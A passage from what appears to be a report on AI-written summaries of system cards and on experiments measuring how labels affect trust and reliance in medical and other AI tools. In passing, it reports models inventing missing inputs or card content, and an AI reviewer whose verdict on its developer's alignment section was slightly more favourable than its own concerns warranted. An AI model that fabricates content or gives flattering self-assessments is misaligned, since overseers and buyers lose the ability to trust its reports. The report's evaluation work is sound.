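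Toma and colleagues also had a model write cards from scratch, using research papers and other files. Of the 48 cards, 26 were entirely right, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. On average the new cards were very close in meaning to the originals, scoring about 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. Sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, scored lower, and these are the sections a hospital most needs. Similarity scores are also a weak safeguard, because two sentences score as almost identical even if one has "low" where the other has "very low".

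When a model has to write from a source that lacks some of the answers, it can leave gaps or fill them with guesses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested ten models, including small versions of GPT-5.1, on writing model and data cards from research papers alone, and found a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. Their measure of completeness is:

completeness = fields filled in both the new card and the reference card / fields filled in the reference card

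The measure counts whether a field is filled, not whether its content is true. Suppose the reference card has 20 filled fields. A model that fills 18 of them but invents the content of four scores 90%, while a model that fills only 14, all correctly, scores 70%. A manager who judged the two cards by how full they looked would choose the less accurate one.

Checking whether several models agree is not reliable either. When building their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had three models draft each card independently. The drafts agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, but mostly because the sources contained little on the subject.

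More recent models can still make up input they were never given. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of 500 prompts that referred to something missing, such as an attachment. The model avoided inventing the missing content 82% of the time, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview. An official who asked for a summary of a system card but forgot to upload it might therefore receive a plausible but invented summary. Anthropic found the successor model, Mythos 5.1, less likely than previous models to hallucinate its inputs.

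The technical record itself now depends partly on AI-written summaries. To look for worrying behaviour during Mythos 5's training, Anthropic had older Claude models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate each summary for anything surprising. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. No team could read that much text unaided, but the researchers would have had difficulty finding anything the older models left out of a summary.

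### Checking a summary

The most basic check is to trace each claim in a summary back to the section it came from. This would have caught the June error in minutes, because the wording of the rating differed between the summary and the section it condensed. It would also have shown that the claim about other developers' models came from a single test. The person checking should copy the original wording beside each claim, including any "but" or "except" that follows.

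This check cannot find omissions, because a finding left out of the summary leaves no claim to trace. Finding omissions requires starting from the record and looking for its findings in the summary, as Toma and colleagues did with their lists of facts. A 300-page card would yield thousands of facts, so a hospital or ministry should limit the list to those most likely to affect its decision. Good candidates are results that are worse than an older model's, outside tests that disagree with the developer's own, and problems whose solution depends on a particular product. The writer should be able to give a reason for leaving out anything on the list.

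A second person should write or review the summary, because writers tend to see what they meant to say. Anthropic tried a version of this using an AI model, Mythos Preview, as the reviewer. It gave the model a draft of the June card's alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the section was a fair account. The model judged the section fair and noted some limits, such as details that Anthropic had withheld for competitive reasons. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly more favourable than the model's own list of concerns seemed to justify.

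The review covered the alignment section but not the executive summary, so it could not have caught the wrong rating in the summary. The reviewer also referred to Mythos 5's behaviour as its own. Before Anthropic told it not to consult its reviews of earlier models, it found them and produced something very similar. A better reviewer would come from outside the developer, check the summary as well as the chapters, and list the most important findings before seeing anyone else's list. If the reviewer is a language model, it should at least come from a different model family than the writer. Zhang and colleagues chose their editing models this way so that no model would favour its own work.

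Testing a summary on readers can show whether it gives the wrong impression even though it is accurate. One group reads the summary, another reads the relevant parts of the record, and both answer the same questions about the decision they face. The table below lists possible questions for the June card, with a guess in the middle column at what readers of the summary would answer.

| Question | Likely answer from the summary | Answer in the record |
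|---|---|---|
| At release, was the new model at least as safe as Opus 4.8 for browsing the web? | Yes, about the same | No, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% |
| We are building our own chatbot for patients. Has the developer dealt with the self-harm problems? | Largely | Only in its own app |
| Is alignment risk the same as for last year's models? | Yes, it "remains" very low | No, it is higher |

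If the two groups answer a question differently, the summary needs another sentence on that point. If both groups get a question wrong, the record itself is probably unclear, and the buyer should ask the developer. Even a test with five or six readers per group would reveal a serious misunderstanding, but it would be too small to measure how common the misunderstanding is.

A summary needs a date and the exact version of the model and the record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks, and Fable 5.2 followed 10 weeks later. Even a current outside review can be incomplete for a new reader. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each system card, so a committee that began with the November review would miss problems that had not changed since June.

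The safeguards need a date too, since the browsing results depended on them as much as on the model. A hospital could put a note like this at the top of its summary:

> This summarises the 25 June 2026 version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. It applies to Fable 5 with the safeguards in use on that date. If the supplier changes the model or the safeguards, readers will need a new summary.

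## Experiments on summaries, trust and reliance

Readers can trust a system too much or too little even when the summary is faithful to the record. To test whether a summary leaves readers with about the right amount of trust, researchers have to compare what readers think and do with how well the system works. Several experiments on cards and labels have instead measured whether readers liked the document or whether it raised their trust.

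### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between a person's trust rating and the system's accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a hospital is considering two tools, one right in 90% of cases and the other in 60%. Committee members who know little about either tool give both a trust rating of 70. Their ratings are 20 points too low for the first tool and 10 points too high for the second, so the average gap is 15 points. The table shows how two labels might change their ratings.

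| | Trust in the 90% tool | Trust in the 60% tool | Average trust | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Reassuring label | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Informative label | 85 | 65 | 75 | 5 |

The reassuring label raises trust twice as much as the informative one but does not improve calibration. An experiment that only asked readers how much they trusted the tools would wrongly favour the reassuring label. Researchers also have to ignore the direction of each gap when averaging. Otherwise too little trust in one tool cancels out too much trust in the other, and a badly calibrated committee looks almost perfectly calibrated.

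However, someone who gives a tool a trust rating of 70 does not necessarily expect it to be right 70% of the time, and a doctor could sensibly give a low rating to a tool that is right 95% of the time if its mistakes could kill. Asking people to estimate the tool's accuracy avoids this problem because the question has a right answer, but the estimate doesn't show what they would do with the tool.

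Other researchers therefore measure how often people accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) and reject correct ones (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures. In 20 of them, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone who agrees with a wrong output followed the AI or made the same mistake independently.

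In an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes, Chen, Luo and Sra (*Engaging with AI*, 2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each and recorded their answers before and after an AI made a suggestion.

| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 281 |
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

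When the AI was wrong, 74% of the final answers were wrong too. That figure overstates over-reliance, because in 264 of those 358 cases the person had been wrong before seeing the AI's suggestion. The 203 cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong are more informative. People kept their right answer in 54% of them, a rate researchers call relative self-reliance. In the 481 cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, people ended up with the right answer only 42% of the time, a rate called relative AI reliance.

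The group therefore relied on the AI both too much and too little. After bad advice, people gave up nearly half of their right answers, yet they failed to benefit from good advice more than half the time. In 62 cases they abandoned a right answer that the AI had confirmed, so some changes were probably careless. The AI's suggestions raised their accuracy from 65% to 68%, while the AI alone would have scored 78%.

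Eighteen of the participants also saw how confident the AI was in each suggestion, alongside their own confidence. Their accuracy improved significantly, but their average trust rating fell from 5.2 to 5.0, a difference that could easily be chance. Eighteen people are too few to settle whether showing confidence levels helps, and Raees and Papangelis list a study in which showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference to appropriate reliance. But the result illustrates that people can make better decisions without trusting a system more, and trust ratings would not have revealed that improvement.

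### Short cards and long documents

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments comparing a short document with a long one. The 235 participants, all recruited in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read about two proposed AI systems in turn and wrote an email supporting or opposing each one. They used the short impact assessment card for one system and a full impact assessment report for the other. The two hypothetical systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a number plate reader in the supermarket's car park.

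| | Email grade with report (out of 5) | Email grade with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People in all three groups wrote better emails and finished sooner with the card than with the report. Members of the public with the card received higher grades than compliance experts with the report. The difference between the card and the report was much larger than any difference due to expertise.

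The grades are weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure how fully an email used the document more than whether the writer reached a sound decision. Two members of the research team graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave high grades to emails that were specific, made a clear recommendation and covered risks, benefits, data and ways to reduce the risks. The card presents most of these under separate headings, so anyone who worked through it from top to bottom would have tended to score well.

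The experiment did not treat any decision as right or wrong. Emails for and against the face-recognition checkout could both receive full marks, and emails that rejected a system scored the same on average as those that recommended it. Bogucka and colleagues did not measure trust either, so the results cannot show whether the card improved calibration.

The report also covered the same topics as the card, in more detail. The experiment tests presentation well, but it doesn't test what happens when a summary omits a fact that would change the decision. Participants needed less than ten minutes on average to read the report and write the email, so the report must have been far shorter than a developer's system card. The advantage of a summary over a 300-page document could be larger, because few people would finish the long version, or smaller, because the summary would have to leave out much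 more.

Most of the developers (58%), compliance experts (58%) and members of the public (70%) preferred the short card to the report. However, one developer found the card "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing, and one compliance expert preferred the report because its detail allowed a thorough analysis.

Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a similar tension between clarity and trust. Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card. Readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. That slightly lower trust is a calibration problem only if the AI deserved more, though a developer might see it as a reason to publish the longer card.

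Another approach is to let readers test the model while they read about it. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Interactive Model Cards*, using a model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. They first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics, all of whom doubted that a non-specialist analyst would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. Crisan and colleagues then built a card that let readers type in their own sentences, dispute the model's answer and see how well it did on particular groups of sentences. The card also displayed a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result.

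The warning addressed a problem from the expert interviews. One expert thought the model performed well on a certain group, then noticed how few examples it contained and changed their mind. If an expert nearly missed this, a hospital manager reading a table of results for different patient groups could easily miss it.

Of the 20 analysts who tried the interactive card, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt overloaded by the text, graphics and options. Everyone saw the standard card first and then received a demonstration of the interactive one, so the order and the extra help may account for some of the preference. Crisan and colleagues wanted the card to encourage what they call productive scepticism, but they did not test in the interviews whether analysts became sceptical of the right things.

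### What raises patients' trust

Experiments can also show which facts on a label readers respond to. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested labels for a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation. They showed 340 American adults 16 pairs of labels and asked which device in each pair they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways, so the researchers could work out how much each item changed the chance that people would pick a device.

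| Change to the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Adding oversight by a health care provider | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Adding the AI's value over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Opt-in instead of opt-out data sharing | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Adding endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
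| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety audits | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

People trusted an accurate device more than an inaccurate one. But adding a line about regulatory approval raised trust at least as much as changing the device's performance from poor to good, even though such a line doesn't show whether a device is excellent or barely adequate.

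The small effect of external validation is more worrying. External validation means testing the device on people from outside the original source of data, and results often get worse in such tests, as they did for Epic's sepsis model. A specialist comparing two devices with the same stated accuracy would probably care a good deal about which figure came from an external test, but external validation changed these participants' chance of trusting a device by less than three percentage points.

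Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference was too abstract for people to connect with their own care. Phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may also have reassured readers that somebody had done the necessary checks. The instructions asked participants to imagine that their own health care provider had recommended the device, which probably reassured them further. A sentence such as "Nobody has tested this device on patients outside the hospital that developed it" might have had a larger effect, but the study did not try one.

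In a second experiment, the same people rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how a patient encounters a new device. After Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how clear, credible and useful people found each label, information on regulatory approval, provider oversight and high performance still made people more willing to use the device. Information on added value no longer had a significant effect on trust or willingness to use the device, and neither did information on external validation.

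Approval and provider oversight also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. This could be reasonable with oversight, since a clinician who checks the results is in effect giving one. It is harder to justify with approval, because a regulator's decision about the device gives a patient little idea whether a particular alert is correct.

High rather than low performance figures raised acceptance by 21 points among participants who were comfortable reading medical material, but by only 8 points among those who were not. Many real patients may therefore respond less to accuracy than the averages suggest, especially since 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

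None of these results measures calibration, because the device did not exist and had no true accuracy to compare with people's trust. The study is most useful as a warning to label writers that the facts that most easily increase trust are not always those that distinguish a good device from a bad one.

### Disclosed limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with performance. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge a real AI model's predictions for 15 photographs of skin lesions. With each photograph, participants saw a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a second score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy,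 but did not make a diagnosis themselves. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates could earn a bonus.

Before starting, participants received one of five introductions to the system. One had no examples. Three others each showed two example predictions, which were both confident, both unsure, or one of each. The fifth showed one confident and one unsure prediction, with a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

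Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and each of six measures of the system's performance. Compared with the introduction without examples, the warning significantly changed the calibration of people's trust in individual predictions on three of the six measures, and of their accuracy estimates on four. The warning's effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as how readily they trusted AI to begin with. Examples without the warning had little effect, whether they made the model look good or bad.

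The introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions matched performance. Which set of 15 photographs people saw accounted for about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand.

Some of that difference is probably due to arithmetic. The researchers mostly measured the gap between people's ratings and the model's performance on the photographs those people had seen. Suppose everybody gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 without paying attention. The gap would be zero for a set in which the model was right 70% of the time, and 20 points for a set in which it was right half the time. The choice of photographs would then explain all the variation in the gap, although nobody had learned anything from them. When Ventura and colleagues analysed the trust ratings themselves,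 the photographs and the introductions mattered about equally, with the photographs accounting for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for a further 5.4%.

Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because they did not find out which predictions were correct. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results might learn much faster.

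Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often influenced their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they had read about. If experience can outweigh a label in this way, a summary probably matters most to people who decide before they have used the system, such as a purchasing committee. A nurse who has worked with a sepsis alert for six months will judge it largely by how often it has been right.

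Participants rated each prediction for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and the three ratings were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Lay people may not separate these ideas without help, so a study that asks them only about trust may largely measure how accurate they think the system is.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disclosure helps people choose a good AI system and use it, which is the more practical question for a decision maker. The study involved 330 people and simulated AI systems of known quality. Participants had 30 decisions to make: ten on whether a skin lesion was malignant, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. They found out immediately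 whether each answer was right and earned about ten cents for each correct one.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. One group saw only the systems' names. A second group also saw an accuracy score for each system, but one in three poor systems had a high score because they did well in tests and badly in use. A third group saw the accuracy score and a data quality score, which together identified every good system. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group.

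Earlier research suggested that people would get about 55% of the answers right on their own. The next table gives the share of right answers they could expect from handing a decision over to a system, calculated from the design of the experiment. The middle two columns are calculated as if people choose at random among the systems that look equally good.

| Poor systems among the ten | Names only | Accuracy score | Both scores |
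|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

With only the names, people should hand decisions over when three systems are poor and decide for themselves otherwise. With the accuracy score, they should also hand decisions over when six are poor. With both scores, they should always hand decisions over, unless they believe they can beat 90% themselves.

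People who saw only the names used the AI systems too little when most were good and too much when most were poor. They improved slightly with practice. The accuracy score helped people avoid poor systems, and they earned considerably more when three or six of the ten were poor. This gain was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. With nine poor systems, the score helped much less, because three of the four systems with a high score were poor.

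The accuracy score helped people decide which system to use, but it did not change how often they handed decisions over. A summary could likewise help a hospital committee pick the better of two products without changing how keen or reluctant it is to use AI in general.

When people had both scores, they could see which system was good and almost always avoided the poor ones, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may dislike the risk of depending on an AI even when it is clearly better than they are. More disclosure would not have helped, because the participants already had all the information they needed.

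The data quality score resembles a maturity level in that it showed people whether a good test result would hold up in use, much as a TCMM performance level shows whether the figures come from the target task. But Erlei and colleagues tested it only with nine poor systems and only 30 people. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much a second score would add when most of the available systems are good, as a hospital might hope after an initial screening.

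The poor systems were also unrealistically bad. Every decision had two options, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and people quickly notice when a system is right only 15% of the time. Real buyers are more likely to be choosing between error rates of 4% and 8%, with no immediate feedback and much more than ten cents at stake.

### A trial of maturity levels

Steinmetz and colleagues report no test of the TCMM with users, and none of the experiments above included maturity levels. Those experiments do show how such a test could work. The main question would be whether decision makers make better decisions when they see the levels alongside a system's performance figures than when they see the figures alone.

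The participants should be people who make such decisions at work, such as members of hospital purchasing committees. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in about half of the 22. Professionals may behave differently. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists rationally combined AI advice with their own judgement, and another in which radiologists made better diagnoses when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain.

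The researchers would need real AI tools whose quality they knew but the participants did not. They could take 24 tools for reading X-rays and run each on several thousand cases that do not appear in any of its documentation. Six should be accurate and well studied, six accurate but little studied, six inaccurate but well studied, and six inaccurate and little studied. This mixture is essential because if the well-studied tools were also the accurate ones, readers who mistook maturity for quality would make good decisions by accident, and the levels would look more helpful than they are.

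The researchers would then assign participants at random to five groups:

| Group | What they receive for each tool |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Its name and purpose |
| Full record | All the developer's documents |
| Label | One page of facts under fixed headings |
| Figures | Error rates from the record |
| Figures and levels | The same error rates, with the five TCMM levels and the expert's notes |

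The summary writers should work only from the record, without seeing the hidden results. Participants should all have the same time per tool, perhaps 15 minutes, because busy officials would not have a week to study the full record. Each participant would judge eight tools, two of each kind, which would take two hours.

For each tool, participants would estimate how many of the next 100 cases it would get wrong. They would also rate their trust and distrust separately, since Scharowski and colleagues found that the two do not fit well on one scale. Then they would choose to adopt the tool, adopt it only if a radiologist checks every output, or reject it. The instructions should state the cost of an error and of a check, so that researchers can calculate the expected loss from each choice.

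A final stage could measure reliance. Participants qualified to read X-rays would interpret 20 of them, see the tool's output and have a chance to change their answers. An accurate tool might make only one mistake in 20 cases, so the researchers would have to include extra mistakes to measure over-reliance. This would make the tool look worse than it is, so the stage should come last.

It is not completely fair to judge the adoption decision by the tool's hidden accuracy, because a committee that insists on checking an untested tool has acted sensibly even if the tool turns out to be excellent. The researchers should therefore also compare each decision with the one specialists make after studying the full record without a time limit.

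The number of participants depends on how small an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose 60% of decisions are right with the figures alone, and the levels would raise this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

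Eight decisions by the same person are likely to be correlated, because some people are more cautious than others. If that correlation is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many decisions, or about 600. That means 75 people per group and 375 in total. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, so this size is realistic, although committee members are harder to recruit than online volunteers. A smaller first trial could compare only the last two groups, with 150 people.

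The four kinds of tool would help explain the result. If people shown the levels adopted more of the inaccurate but well-studied tools than people shown only the figures, they would probably be reading maturity as quality. If they mainly asked for more checks on the little-studied tools, they would be using the levels as Steinmetz and colleagues intended. If people given the full record did worse than people given one page, it would suggest that a good summary is more useful than the whole record when readers have 15 minutes.

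A trial with a fixed set of tools could not show how developers would respond to the scores. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. Public report cards on health care also changed how providers behaved, but some providers began to select patients by risk. An AI developer whose customers asked for TCMM levels might run the missing tests, or might define the target task so narrowly that existing tests covered it. Researchers could find out how developers respond only after buyers started asking for the levels.
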